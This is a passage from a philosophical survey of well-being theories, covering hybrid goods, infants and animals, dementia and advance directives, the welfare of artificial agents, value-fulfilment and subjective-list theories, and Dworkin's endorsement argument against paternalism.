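In a chapter on hybrid goods, Wall and Sobel (2025) apply their distinction to single elements of well-being. Part of a hybrid good's value depends on the person's warrantless attitudes, and part comes from the good's objective features. Wall and Sobel discuss friendship as well as the grass counter. For example, a friend's loyalty may be objectively valuable, while her dry jokes may be good for someone only because he happens to like them.

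They also connect hybrid goods with choices between options that are incommensurably good. Suppose a woman could become a cellist or a botanist. Neither career is objectively better, but they are not exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary for the botanist would not settle the matter. If she likes the cello more, that alone may make music the better life for her. None of the rules in the table can represent her choice, because they all require a single number for the value of each career.

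## Infants, animals and people who cannot endorse

A woman choosing between the cello and botany can ask herself which life she likes more, but a newborn baby can't ask herself anything. The baby still has good weeks and bad ones. A week in which she is warm and well fed is better for her than one in which she is cold and hungry. If nothing benefits anyone without their considered approval, the two weeks seem to be equally good for her. The argument against such a theory is short:

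1. Some things benefit newborn babies.
2. Newborn babies cannot hold the attitude that the theory requires.
3. Therefore, a thing can benefit someone who does not hold that attitude.

Hardly anyone denies that some things benefit babies, so the argument's success depends on which attitude a theory requires. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, Eden Lin uses it against the theory that a thing is good for someone if and only if they believe it is. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, quotes Lin's remark that newborns "like some things and are averse to others". They may even have beliefs, but surely not beliefs about what is good for them. Lin adds that even if some real newborns had such beliefs, we could imagine babies who lacked them and still did well or badly.

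The argument applies equally to joint-necessity theories, because adding a requirement of objective value doesn't make the attitude any easier to hold. The only attitude Kagan's theory requires is pleasure, which babies feel. Raz's theory requires the pursuit of goals, and would exclude the baby's warm week without his exception for biological needs. Dworkin's endorsement constraint, taken literally, excludes everything in the baby's life.

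### Asking for less than endorsement

Theorists can avoid the problem by requiring a simpler attitude than endorsement. Fanciullo's engagement constraint requires only some positive feeling, such as finding something attractive or engaging. He thinks any being capable of well-being can feel this way, so the constraint excludes none of them. The baby has such feelings, as do a dog and a woman who has had a profound cognitive impairment since birth. She has no language and makes no plans, but she laughs when her brother visits and relaxes in warm water.

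Joint-necessity theorists who require enjoyment can say the same, but they must also find something good that each of the three enjoys. The brother's visits are easy because Parfit's examples of goods include being loved. The warm water is as difficult for them as Ajay's bedtime drink. Kagan's suggestion that bodily pleasure is enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body seems more natural for a dog chasing a ball than it did for Ajay.

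This reply works for infants, animals and people who cannot endorse, but it gives up the endorsement requirement. Dorsey wanted people to be sovereign over their own good, and a dog does not exercise that sovereignty by wagging its tail.

### What a being could value, or will value

A theorist who wants to keep requiring a more demanding attitude might appeal, as Railton does, to the attitude the baby would have if she were fully informed. Skelton (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, objects that informing a young child so thoroughly seems to turn her into an adult, who no longer has a child's perspective. Her fully informed self might also sacrifice the child's good for the good of the adult she will become.

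Skelton has a similar objection to Richard Brandt's theory, which counts the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Brandt's procedure is supposed to help people find out what they truly value, but a young child has no developed values to find. The objection is at least as strong for a dog. A dog that could assess its options with full information would be so unlike the actual dog that its preferences would be little evidence of what is good for the actual one.

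The theorist could instead say that warmth is good for the baby because she will probably grow up to be glad that her parents kept her warm. But some babies die within weeks, and warmth was good for them too. The dog and the woman will never make such a judgement. Even for a baby who grows up, it is strange to say that a blanket benefits her because of an opinion she will form twenty years later.

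We could also say that the baby and the woman belong to a species whose members can usually endorse things, but this doesn't cover the dog and explains little about the woman. The resonance constraint was supposed to connect her good with her own attitudes, and other people's ability to endorse things doesn't do that.

### Different theories for different beings

Some philosophers require the demanding attitude only of those who are capable of it and adopt another theory for everyone else. In *Human and Animal Well‐Being* (2021), Donald Bruckner keeps his reason-giving test for humans and develops a separate desire theory for animals. Together, the two theories can account for what benefits the dog. But the boundary between them has to follow ability rather than species, because the baby and the woman can't offer reasons either. If it followed species, nothing would benefit them, though some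 things would benefit the dog.

*In defence of welfare subjectivism* proposes that a person's well-being depends on their judgements about what is good or bad for them, or on their desires if they are incapable of such judgements. Infants, animals and people who cannot endorse still have desires, so on this view things can benefit them.

Fanciullo also mentions that Benjamin Yelle, like Bruckner, accepts different theories of well-being for infants and adults. Fanciullo notes that both are sympathetic to something like the resonance constraint, and thinks that anyone not already committed to it will see little reason to have more than one theory.

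Kelley describes Lin's objection to all such divisions. Suppose that pleasure is what benefits babies, and that one baby has a great deal of it. She grows up and becomes able to judge that things are good for her, but never does. If her well-being now depends on her judgements, it drops to zero, although she has the same pleasures as before. Lin asks what could explain why those pleasures "are suddenly of no benefit at all".

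Dorsey thinks that whatever is good for a being must have a certain kinship with it, and that this kinship differs between kinds of being. For those who can value things, valuing something creates the kinship. On his view, a child who acquires this ability becomes a different kind of being, so different things are good for her.

Kelley argues that this explanation doesn't apply to adults who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. He imagines Felicity, a philosophy professor who came to believe this in graduate school. She later had a happy marriage, loving children and many friends, and became an expert pianist. He also imagines Mallory, who reached the same conclusion but spent the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors tortured her daily. Both women are able to judge what is good for them, and both judge that nothing is. On the theory Dorsey defends, Felicity's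 later life is therefore no better for her than Mallory's is for Mallory.

Dorsey's explanation has a further weakness, even in the case of the child. It may show why new things become good for her when she learns to value, but not why the old ones should stop being good. Some subjectivists propose that, for every being, the attitude that counts is the most sophisticated one it can have. A baby's pleasure then benefits her because pleasure is the most sophisticated attitude she can have. But this rule also implies that her pleasures stop counting once she becomes capable of a more sophisticated attitude.

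### Whether one theory must cover everyone

In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), Lin defends invariabilism, the view that the same theory of well-being is true of every welfare subject, meaning every being whose life can go well or badly for it. Skelton, Black and Forsberg discuss his two main reasons in *Treating Adolescents Differently*. He thinks invariabilism is simpler than its rival, variabilism, and he can find nothing to explain why a theory would be true of some subjects but not others.

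The obvious explanation is that subjects have different abilities. A dog can't appreciate the paintings in the National Portrait Gallery, so it is natural to say that appreciating them is good for people but not for dogs. Lin replies that it could be good for dogs too, in the sense that a dog would benefit if it managed to appreciate them. He compares this to lying, which can be wrong even for an agent who is unable to lie, since any lie they told would be wrong.

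Skelton and colleagues doubt the comparison. They find it hard to imagine such an agent, and suspect that the agent would have no duty not to lie, just as a foetus has none. But they admit that Lin's view may not need the comparison. Someone who can't feel pleasure would presumably benefit from it if she could, and that is all Lin means by saying that pleasure is good for her. Their main complaint is that this makes invariabilism irrelevant in practice, where we want to know what would make actual individuals better off. Lin allows that goods a being can't have may not matter in practice.

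Lin's reply helps a theorist with a long list of goods, but not one who requires endorsement. A dog that gets nothing from portraits can still benefit from food and company. But if every benefit requires endorsement, a dog that cannot endorse anything gets no benefits at all, even if it would benefit were it able to endorse things. Lin accepts that invariabilism rules out many current theories.

Fletcher, in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that hedonism, desire theories and objective lists all assume invariabilism, and that many objections to them arise only because of this assumption. Skelton and colleagues add that a theory's simplicity is no reason to accept it if a more complicated one fits our convictions better. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Lin's question about the growing child, which isn't about simplicity.

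### Young children and adolescents

Skelton applies a hybrid theory to young children. He thinks a toddler does well when she is happy in things worthy of happiness, which include intellectual activity, loving relationships and play. He uses "happiness" to mean something like satisfaction, which includes quiet contentment as well as pleasure. He adapts the usual goods to fit her age. For example, her friendships can be valuable even though they involve no long-term plans and may not last.

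To show that happiness isn't enough, Skelton compares two afternoons that would make a child equally happy, both at the time and later. She spends one with her friends and the other watching television. He thinks we would still consider the first better for her. To show that happiness is necessary, he describes a girl who works hard at ice hockey, enjoys every stage of learning it, and makes the top team, where she feels nothing. Skelton denies that she is now faring well. Someone who knew that she would never enjoy it might urge her to continue out of duty to her teammates, but couldn't credibly tell her that continuing would be good for her.

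Hurka reached the opposite conclusion about Tiger Woods, who enjoys many things besides his golf. The girl's example is weaker than it looks, because her complete lack of enjoyment on the ice may distract us from any small benefit that her skill brings her.

Skelton admits that a child who enjoys a sweet drink or laughs at a mindless joke is somewhat better off. He calls this "low welfare" and reserves full welfare for being happy in something worthy. His theory therefore has the same structure as the rule based on Mill, E + 0.5EG, on which enjoyment counts on its own but value counts only when it is enjoyed. A toddler can do everything the theory requires. With suitable lists of activities, it could also cover a dog, which can play, and the woman with the impairment, who has a loving relationship with her brother. Skelton offers it only for young children, however, and does not think one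 theory has to fit everyone.

Adolescents are a harder case because they have values of their own. Skelton and colleagues describe two sixteen-year-olds, both competent to decide, who need blood transfusions to survive. Sam consents and Hilary refuses, each because of their own values. It seems plausible that Sam's consent settles the matter but that a parent or a court may override Hilary's refusal. Their explanation is that adolescents benefit from "shielding", which means protection from the full effect of their own decisions. They count shielding as good in itself for adolescents, along with happiness, autonomy and caring relationships.

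Shielding is probably not good in itself. It seems to be valuable for Hilary because it keeps him alive, and he may resent it. If he does, a strict resonance constraint implies that it is not an intrinsic good for him. Overriding his refusal could still be best for him because of the life it makes possible, and we can explain this without positing a special good for adolescents.

Skelton and colleagues think that well-being depends mostly on objective goods in early childhood and mostly on a person's attitudes in adulthood. Andrée-Anne Cormier and Mauro Rossi object that there is no plausible tipping point at which the standard changes, and no principled reason for a good of childhood to stop counting. Skelton and colleagues reply that the change happens over a period rather than at a single point, and that a person's growing ability to reflect on their desires explains it.

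A gradual change removes the sudden drop in Lin's example, but it doesn't explain why pleasure would lose all its value as the girl grows up. Skelton and colleagues also say that pleasure may remain important in adult life. This is the better answer, but it weakens the case for separate theories. If pleasure benefits people at every age, and reflective attitudes make further goods available to people who can form such attitudes, a single theory could cover the baby and the adult. It would have to be one of the looser hybrid or pluralist theories, since a strict endorsement requirement would exclude the baby's pleasures.

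### Dementia

People with dementia, unlike infants, have endorsed things in the past, and what they once endorsed can conflict with what they enjoy now. The best-known case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Ronald Dworkin discusses in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She painted, ate peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and looked through mystery novels, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, when she was fully competent, she had signed a document saying that if she developed Alzheimer's, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. If she then catches pneumonia, her doctors have to choose between following her earlier instructions and preserving a life she seems to enjoy.

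Dworkin thinks they should follow the document, both to respect her autonomy and for her own good. He gives her critical interests, which concern what she judged to make her life worthwhile, priority over her interest in pleasant experiences. Carter explains in *Still There* that Dworkin discounts what such patients want now because, at least in the later stages, they can no longer reflect on how the shape of their life as a whole affects its value.

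In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, valuing something does not require a conception of one's whole life. A man who can't remember his career may still think it important to help the person beside him, and feel ashamed when he fails. If so, he still has values as well as pleasures, and these values can conflict with his earlier ones.

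This reply covers only patients who still value something, and it is not obvious that Margo does. Hawkins offers a reply that does not depend on valuing. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, she examines three ways of arguing from a patient's past desires that it is best for them to die, and finds flaws in each. The one she considers most interesting relies on the idea that a person's good depends partly on the shape of their life as a whole. According to *Eudaimonia and well-being*, she allows for other arguments that instructions like Margo's have moral authority, so they might bind her doctors even if following them would be bad for her.

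Hawkins's conclusion fits her version of the resonance constraint. Margo responds positively to her painting, so the constraint lets it be good for her. She has forgotten her old wish. Under the constraint, fulfilling that wish could be good for her now only if she would welcome its fulfilment on learning of it, which seems unlikely. Dworkin's defenders can answer that a person's good isn't limited to what they respond to at the time. A desire theorist who counts desires over a whole life would have to give some weight to Margo's wish about how her life should end.

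*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that philosophers who side with patients' earlier wishes are out of touch with clinical practice, which favours what patients express after the onset of dementia. It holds that dementia is a transformative experience and that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate. But a transformation can leave someone with preferences that do them no good, as addiction does. Margo's happiness is better evidence about what is good for her now than the fact that dementia has transformed her.

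Hybrid theorists disagree about Margo the same way they disagree about babies. Her painting can benefit her if the required attitude is enjoyment. If the required attitude is endorsement, painting benefits her only if she can still judge it worth doing, and Dworkin's conclusion becomes much easier to accept.

### Artificial agents

Some artificial agents might, unlike babies, be able to evaluate things but feel nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that Rawls considered sufficient for political personhood. They do not think that current systems have these capacities, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. If such an agent judged certain things worth having in its own existence, it would be hard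 to call them alien to it, so a constraint that requires only valuing would allow them to be good for it. Fanciullo's constraint would not, because the agent has no feelings. But even an agent that meets the resonance constraint may have no well-being, because the constraint is only a necessary condition. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that an agent can be autonomous, and deserve respect for its autonomy, without being a welfare subject. We might then owe such an agent a say in what happens to it, even though nothing could be good or bad for it.

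## Value fulfilment and subjective lists

Most adults, unlike newborn babies, can say what matters to them. Several philosophers think a theory of well-being can be based on this alone, without any list of objectively valuable things. They agree with defenders of such lists that a good life depends on something more stable than whatever a person happens to want, but they look for that stability in the person's own psychology.

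Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, presents the value fulfilment theory as a way out of a trade-off. It is hard to see why well-being is such an important aim if it is just a matter of what people happen to want or enjoy, or why a particular person should pursue it if it depends on things that have nothing to do with her psychology. Tiberius appeals only to attitudes, specifically values, because people already hold their values to standards and expect to have reasons for them.

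### Values and their fulfilment

On Tiberius's account, a person fully values something when her motives, emotions and judgement agree about it. A woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. She also considers how she is doing as a parent when she asks how well her life is going. A man who thinks opera matters but is bored by every performance does not fully value it, because his emotions don't match his judgement.

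The value-fulfilment theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils what she values. The values must suit her emotions, she must be able to realise them together, and she must see them as making her life go well. She fulfils a value when she succeeds by its standards and still thinks that those standards matter. If a father believes he is close to his son, but the son dreads his visits, the father has not fulfilled the value he places on being close. The theory therefore deals with Nozick's experience machine as easily as a desire theory does.

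Tiberius illustrates the theory with Bob, whose main values are meaningful work and family life. Suppose he is a lawyer who sees his children only at weekends. Tiberius thinks Bob is unlikely to do best by giving up one value and putting everything into the other, because moderate success in both may add up to more than great success in one. Extra hours at work bring less and less progress, and doing nothing but work would probably damage his health and reduce his enjoyment, both of which he presumably cares about too.

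Bob can also reconsider what his values require. He may have assumed that "meaningful work", a very general value, means becoming a partner in his firm. If he came to find a less demanding legal job just as meaningful, he could succeed at both work and family. His new set of values would be better than the old one by his own standards, whether or not families are objectively worth more than partnerships. Tiberius gives the similar case of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment but has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. She might fulfil the same values through another art.

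Bob may not have a single best life. Tiberius thinks each person has a set of roughly equally good lives open to them, and the set changes as they make choices. Teaching, medicine and baking may be equally promising for a young person, but not for someone who has practised law for twenty years.

Some values are bad for a person because they prevent her from fulfilling too many of her others. For someone with anorexia, the value of thinness competes with her health and even her survival, and she can't fulfil any values if she is dead. Other conflicts are harder to settle. Joe is a gay evangelical Christian who loves a church that rejects his sexuality. If he also values romantic relationships, his values conflict, and a friend might urge him to change churches. But he may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would mean damnation, or he may not care much about romance. His friend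 can use the theory to work out what she needs to learn about him, but it may not settle which value he should give up, because a life without this church and a life without romance could each be an improvement by his own standards.

Tiberius is therefore cautious about overriding anyone's values for their own good. She thinks it can make sense if the values are harmful, the person could change, and the helper knows enough and has the right relationship with them. She applies these conditions more strictly to coercion than to advice.

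According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Tiberius's 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* is unclear about the role of emotion. The review describes a strong-willed ascetic who lives by her judgements even though her feelings conflict with them. If this conflict matters only because it usually leads to failure, her life can go well, which many people will find hard to accept. But if her life goes badly because it frustrates her emotional nature, then emotional fulfilment seems to matter in its own right, whatever she judges valuable.

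### Identification and projects

Raibley (2010) reaches a similar theory in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* by considering desires that have little to do with what a person cares about. A diner may want ketchup very intensely for a minute, and a compulsive hand-washer wants to wash his hands all day. Theories that weigh desires by their felt intensity imply that both benefit greatly from getting what they want.

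For Raibley, a person values something when she has a favouring attitude towards it and stably identifies with that attitude. She identifies with it when it doesn't feel alien to her, she approves of it wholeheartedly, and she treats it as a reason for acting. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes therefore doesn't value smoking. Raibley doesn't require a judgement of objective worth, since someone can value running a marathon without any opinion about whether marathons are worthwhile.

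Raibley calls his theory "well-being as agential flourishing". A person does well to the degree that she resembles an ideal agent, who has values, realises them through her own activity, and is firmly disposed to keep doing so. Health and good cheer are part of this disposition, so he counts them as good in themselves as well as useful. He can therefore say that someone who values a brain-damaging drug directly harms herself by taking it, because she weakens her ability to realise any values at all. But his theory also implies that losing her health is bad in itself for a woman who doesn't care about it, which is the sort of verdict that people usually object to in objective theories.

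Raibley and Tiberius have since written a chapter, *Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good*, for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, they hold that caring about things in an unconflicted way is directly good for a person, and so is realising what she cares about. On this view, someone who has stopped caring about anything has lost a good, even though she has no values left to frustrate.

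Dale Dorsey also bases well-being on valuing, but gives projects a special place. In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey argues that a successful project benefits a person at the times when she values it. Suppose a woman spends her thirties campaigning for a public park, which opens when she is fifty and no longer interested. On this view, the park's opening makes her thirties go better for her, but not her fifties.

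Dorsey also asks what a person would think under better conditions, but he uses the answer to identify what she really values now, not to replace her values with those of a better-informed self. A man who has only read about sailing may say that he values it, and his likely reaction to a week at sea bears on whether he does. In a talk, Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders of idealising have overlooked how different its roles can be. Dorsey's version is less open to the complaint that it imposes a stranger's preferences, but it can't correct a bad value that really is the person's own.

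Dorsey's emphasis on projects makes his theory less purely subjective than it first appears. He allows a project to be worth more to someone than the strength of her attitude towards it would suggest. Fritts, in *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, quotes Eden Lin's definition of subjectivism, on which a thing is good for someone in proportion to the strength of the attitude it satisfies. On Dorsey's theory a project can be worth more than that proportion allows, so something besides the attitude must account for the rest of its value.

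### Several goods, each involving an attitude

Tiberius, Raibley and Dorsey each give one kind of attitude the central role. Lin (2016) argues that subjectivists should instead accept several basic goods, each involving a favouring attitude, a view he calls a subjective list theory. His example, disjunctive desire satisfactionism, combines the familiar theories that people benefit when they actually get what they want and that they benefit when they believe they have got it.

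Suppose a man wants his daughter to win a race and spends the evening delighted because a mistaken message told him she had won. The first theory implies that the evening is no better for him than if he had heard nothing. Lin objects that anyone who takes pleasure in something is better off during the pleasure, other things being equal. The second theory is consistent with Lin's claim, but it implies that the man gains nothing more if his daughter really has won. If real and apparent satisfaction are separate goods, he gets only apparent satisfaction if the message is mistaken and both if it is true.

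Lin doesn't accept the theory himself. In *Philosopher Spotlight* (2021), he explains that he rejects subjectivism because of what it implies about newborns and leans towards an objective list of goods that includes something like satisfied desire.

Guy Fletcher's list looks very similar to a subjective one, because its goods all involve positive attitudes. His theory would seem to count as subjectivist under Lin's rough definition, on which every basic good involves favouring attitudes. Fritts quotes a stricter definition, on which a thing must be good for someone *because* it satisfies an attitude. Fletcher's theory does not meet this definition, since he does not explain the value of friendship that way.

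This difference in explanation also affects which things benefit people. If a man longs to visit every railway station in Wales, Lin's subjective list implies that visiting them all benefits him simply because he wants to. On Fletcher's list, it benefits him only if it counts as an achievement or brings him pleasure or another listed good. A man who is fond of his friends but has no desire to have friends still benefits from friendship on Fletcher's list. On the subjective list, he benefits only from the particular things he wants, such as his friends' company on a Friday night.

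### When mood overrules values

The theories discussed so far all give great authority to what a person values or wants. In *The subjective intuition*, Hawkins (2010) thinks some people's evaluations are too distorted to deserve that authority. Savita, for example, grew up believing that women should be subservient, and that living this way is good for her as well as for others. Her husband is unkind and works her hard, and she is always hungry because the men and boys eat first. Full information might not change her mind, since she could learn all about more equal ways of life and still rank them below her ideal of womanhood.

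Hawkins proposes a theory that combines two subjective elements, which are a person's informed preferences and her affective state. By an affective state, she means the lasting dispositions that underlie moods and emotions and colour how a person sees herself. We imagine ranking a person's possible lives from 0, for extremely negative affect, to 10, for very positive affect. Somewhere on the scale, which Hawkins places at 5 for simplicity, a person's sense of her own worth becomes badly distorted. The theory then ranks her possible lives by these rules:

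- Any life above the line is better for her than any life below it.
- Among lives above the line, her informed preferences decide. If she prefers one set of values at level 6 to another at level 8, the life at level 6 is better.
- Among lives below the line, affect decides, and her preferences only break ties. A life at level 5 is better than one at level 3, even if the second embodies the values she ranks highest.

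Woodard classifies this as a hybrid of two subjective factors, which is holist but not a joint-necessity theory.

Suppose medication would raise Martha, the artist whose depressions contribute to her work, from level 3 to level 6, but she would create less. The theory implies that the medicated life is better for her, however strongly she prefers her art. If her choice were between levels 6 and 8, her preference for art would determine which life was better for her.

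Hawkins gives two reasons for overruling severely depressed people, that they suffer and that they undervalue themselves and their projects. The second reason is weaker if Martha formed her preference between episodes, when she was well. Her suffering is then the only reason left, and it is less clear that avoiding it must outweigh everything she values. The line also creates a jump like the one in Sarch's threshold theory. A life just above the line with nothing she values is better for her than a life just below it with everything she values. Hawkins calls the theory "SKETCH" and does not claim to have worked out the details.

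Severe depression is a problem for value-fulfilment theories too. Tiberius thinks that life goes badly for a depressed person who finds no value in anything, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that her theory can't explain why, since such a person has no values that could go unfulfilled. The joint chapter with Raibley only partly answers this objection, because losing a good is not the same as suffering something bad. A related objection is that theories like Tiberius's can't explain why pain and nausea are bad. In *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, Tiberius and DeYoung (2022) argue that a version informed by psychology can.

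Many depressed people still care about things. In *Explaining Emotional Pain with Affective Perspectives* (2025), Hawkins describes depression as a state in which a person has mostly negative thoughts about what matters most to her. A depressed mother may be convinced that she is failing her children when she is looking after them well. She is succeeding by the standards of her values, so a theory based only on success would overestimate how well she is doing. Tiberius can account for this by saying that the mother lacks the positive feelings that are part of valuing, while Hawkins can appeal directly to how terrible she feels.

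### Worthless values, instilled values and unvalued pleasures

The table summarises how these theories treat three kinds of case that pose problems for subjectivism. The last row is for a joint-necessity theory that requires enjoyment.

| Theory | Worthless values | Values instilled by oppression or manipulation | Pleasures the person does not value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value fulfilment | Count if they suit her and fit her other values | Count on the same terms | Count only if they help fulfil something else she values |
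| Agential flourishing | Count unless they weaken her as an agent | Count if she stably identifies with them | Count only as part of happiness or as a response to success |
| Dorsey's projects | Count if she really values them | Count if she really values them | Do not count |
| Lin's subjective list | Count | Count | Count if taken in something |
| Fletcher's objective list | Count only through goods such as pleasure | Count only through goods on the list | Count |
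| Hawkins's threshold | Count above the line | Count above the line | Count only by improving her affective state |
| Joint necessity | Do not count | Count only if their objects are good and she enjoys them | Count only if taken in something good |

Tiberius can criticize the icicle man if he is neglecting his health or his friends. But if he is healthy, content and cares about nothing else, she has no grounds for criticism. Her reviewer notes that she accepts a similar conclusion about the grass counter under certain conditions.

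Fritts uses a more disturbing case against Daniel Hausman, who thinks people flourish by building a coherent life around activities they are devoted to. Jill is a devoted cannibal with a circle of like-minded friends. She falls ill and must choose between a treatment that will soften her teeth and one that will leave her without a leg. Hausman's theory implies that she should give up the leg, but Fritts thinks keeping it would be better for her.

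The case seems to test something other than worthless values. If Jill were a devoted trumpeter whose playing depended on her teeth, choosing to keep them would look much more reasonable. So we probably object to the killing. Fritts would agree that the immorality matters, and she wants subjectivists to accept moral limits on well-being. But these limits would not exclude the icicle man, who harms nobody.

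These theories deal with oppression most easily when it makes people miserable. Hawkins can say that Savita is wrong about her life if it puts her below the line, and Tiberius can say that constant hunger frustrates the value Savita presumably places on her health. A well-fed and cheerful Savita is a harder case. Hawkins suggests that we would then more readily accept that she simply has different values from ours. A joint-necessity theorist can still deny that subservience does her any good.

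Manipulation raises a different problem, because a manipulator may instil good values. Raibley considers a drug that makes people value further doses of it, identify with that value and treat it as a reason. He accepts that the doses could benefit them, and argues that any subjective theory must accept something similar. Joint-necessity theorists face a version of this case too. If a drug made the reluctant student love chemistry, her knowledge would begin to benefit her, because the theory sets no condition on how she came to love it. Someone who objects to the drug itself needs a further condition, such as Wayne Sumner's requirement that people's satisfaction with their lives be informed and free of influences that prevent critical reflection. Any of the theories in the table could add this.

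Unvalued pleasures divide the theories more sharply. Raibley imagines a woman who is repelled by the idea of electrically induced ecstasy but is tricked into spending the rest of her life in that state. Hedonists must say that her life goes wonderfully. Raibley denies that the pleasure is directly good for her, since she doesn't identify with it and it is neither ordinary good cheer nor a response to success. His verdict is convincing for this woman, who rejects the pleasure, but less so for people who enjoy dancing and have never thought about whether they value it. Raibley can still count their enjoyment as good for them if it contributes to their general good mood.

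Pallies holds nearly the opposite view from Raibley, that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for them. Hawkins has since developed a position between the two. In *Faring Well*, which describes a book in progress, she ranks attitudes by their authority, with valuing above liking. An activity a person likes is good for her unless she disvalues it. On this view, the dancers benefit and the woman with the electrodes does not. Her view seems the most plausible of the three. It also abandons the idea that people must value a thing to benefit from it.

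### The price compared with joint necessity

These subjective theories don't have to say what has objective value and why, which is the most awkward task for a joint-necessity theorist. They can also allow that a man who loves his weekly bowling benefits from it, whether or not bowling is on anyone's list of goods. But some of them still face the complaint about unenjoyed achievement. If Tiger Woods values golf only for the money, his skill is not in itself good for him on Tiberius's theory, Raibley's or Dorsey's.

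In return, these theories have to accept that some worthless pursuits benefit people, and they need other standards to limit the implausible results. Tiberius requires values to suit a person's emotions, Raibley requires his ideal agent to be healthy, and Hawkins's line applies even to people who can't see that misery is bad for them. Each standard refers only to the person's own psychology or functioning, so it is less controversial than a claim that chemistry is worth knowing. But each can also override a person's own view of her life, and subjectivists have to explain why it should when objective value shouldn't.

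The two approaches often give the same advice. Tiberius says that someone who wants to help another person should begin with values that nearly everyone shares, including health, pleasure, friendship, close family ties and security. A joint-necessity theorist with a conventional list would begin in almost the same place. They would disagree about a healthy, cheerful icicle man with no other interests. Tiberius would have good reason to help him find more trucks, while the joint-necessity theorist would try to interest him in something else.

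## Endorsement as an argument against paternalism

A joint-necessity theorist would try to interest the cheerful icicle man in something else. If that failed, a government that shared the theorist's view of icicles could ban his trucks and send him to music lessons. This would be paternalism, which people usually understand as "restriction of a person's liberty, against her will, for her own good", as Arneson explains in *Description of Research*.

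Many liberals reply that the man has a right to waste his winters. Ronald Dworkin replies that the policy won't work, because a life the man doesn't believe in can't be better for him. Dworkin made this argument in a lecture, *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), and again in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000).

### Volitional and critical interests

Dworkin distinguishes two ways a life can go well for someone. People's volitional interests are in getting what they want, just because they want it. His own include sailing well and avoiding the dentist, though he wouldn't be making a mistake if he didn't care about sailing. People's critical interests are in things that make their lives better and that they would be wrong not to want, so they can be mistaken about these interests. Dworkin's examples include being close to his children and having some success in his work.

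Volitional paternalism makes people do what will get them something they already want. Seat-belt laws, for example, are based on the assumption that drivers want to avoid injury. Critical paternalism tries to give people better lives than the ones they think good, and Dworkin says this kind is self-defeating.

The line between volitional and critical paternalism is not always clear. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) considers a ban on unsafe ski runs, which Dworkin might count as volitional because skiers want to enjoy themselves and survive. But people looking for the best way to live also want a good life, so a government could say that banning immoral ways of life gives them what they want. Dworkin can answer that the skier agrees that a fatal fall would be bad, while the person whose way of life is banned doesn't agree that it was bad. This reply works when people's wants are fairly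 specific, but almost any intervention serves some want if we describe the want vaguely enough.

### Why forced prayer does a man no good

Suppose a government threatens to imprison a man unless he prays every day. He has no religious belief, but he kneels and says the words. Suppose also that prayer really is valuable. Whether his life is now better depends on what endorsement contributes, and Dworkin contrasts two views:

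- On the additive view, the prayers already improve his life, and it would improve further if he endorsed them.
- On the constitutive view, the prayers add nothing to the value of his life unless he endorses them.

Dworkin holds the constitutive view. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts his example of a misanthrope who thinks other people's love for him is worthless. Dworkin concludes that their love doesn't make the misanthrope's life better for him.

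Endorsement is not sufficient for an activity to improve someone's life, however. Clayton (2002) notes in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* that Dworkin thinks playing the piano well might improve the life of someone who accepts its value, while being a couch potato might not, even if they endorse it. Dworkin's account of critical interests is therefore a joint-necessity theory, which requires both value and endorsement. It requires more than the resonance constraint, since a warm feeling can satisfy some versions of that constraint.

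Ronald Dworkin defends the endorsement requirement with what he calls the challenge model, on which a life is like a performance and living well means responding in the right way to one's circumstances. The motives behind a performance matter, so a dancer whose partner drags him through the right steps hasn't danced well. On the rival impact model, a life's value depends on its consequences for the rest of the world, so a great discovery counts in full whatever the discoverer thought of it.

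We can set out the argument like this:

1. Critical paternalism aims to make people's lives better by making them live in ways they don't believe are better.
2. How good a life is depends on how well the person responds to the challenge of living it.
3. A person responds well only by acting from the right motives, which include the belief that what they are doing is worth doing.
4. So no part of a life makes it better for the person unless the person endorses it. This is the endorsement constraint.
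5. People who act under threat and against their convictions don't endorse what they are doing.
6. So what the threat makes them do doesn't make their lives better.
7. Critical paternalism therefore defeats itself, because it can't produce the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

Will Kymlicka, another liberal philosopher, states the conclusion in a popular form: "No life goes better by being led from the outside". He uses it to argue against state perfectionism, the view that governments should promote good ways of living.

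Hurka objects that Kymlicka's conclusion is supported only by a strong version of the constraint, on which an activity has no value without endorsement. On a weaker version, the activity only has less value, so an excellent activity that a person does unwillingly may still be worth more than a trivial one they endorse. But the strong version is hard to believe. Sládeček (2021), discussing Hurka in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were all dissatisfied with extraordinary work of their own.

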